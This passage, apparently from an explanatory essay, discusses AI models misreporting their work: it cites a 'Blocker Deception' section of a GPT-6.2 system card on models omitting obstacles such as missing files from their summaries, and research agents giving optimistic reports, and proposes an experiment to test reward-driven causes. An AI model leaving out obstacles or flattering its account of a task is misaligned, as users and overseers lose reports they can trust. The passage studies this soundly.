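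The omissions that OpenAI measured are better candidates for misreporting, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the subject in a section titled "Blocker Deception". A missing file leaves an error message in the task record, so the model had access to the relevant information. Instructions reduce the omissions, which also suggests that the model can usually report the obstacle. This evidence distinguishes omitting an obstacle from failing to detect it, but it does not show why the model omitted it. The model might have learned that complaints lower its reward, or that users prefer short summaries.

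Trehan and Chopra believe their research agents are optimistic because training rewards models for being agreeable, but they did not test this. A suitable experiment would train copies of one model on the same tasks, rewarding some copies for reports that people like and others for reports that match the logs. It would then compare how the copies report failures that did not appear in training.
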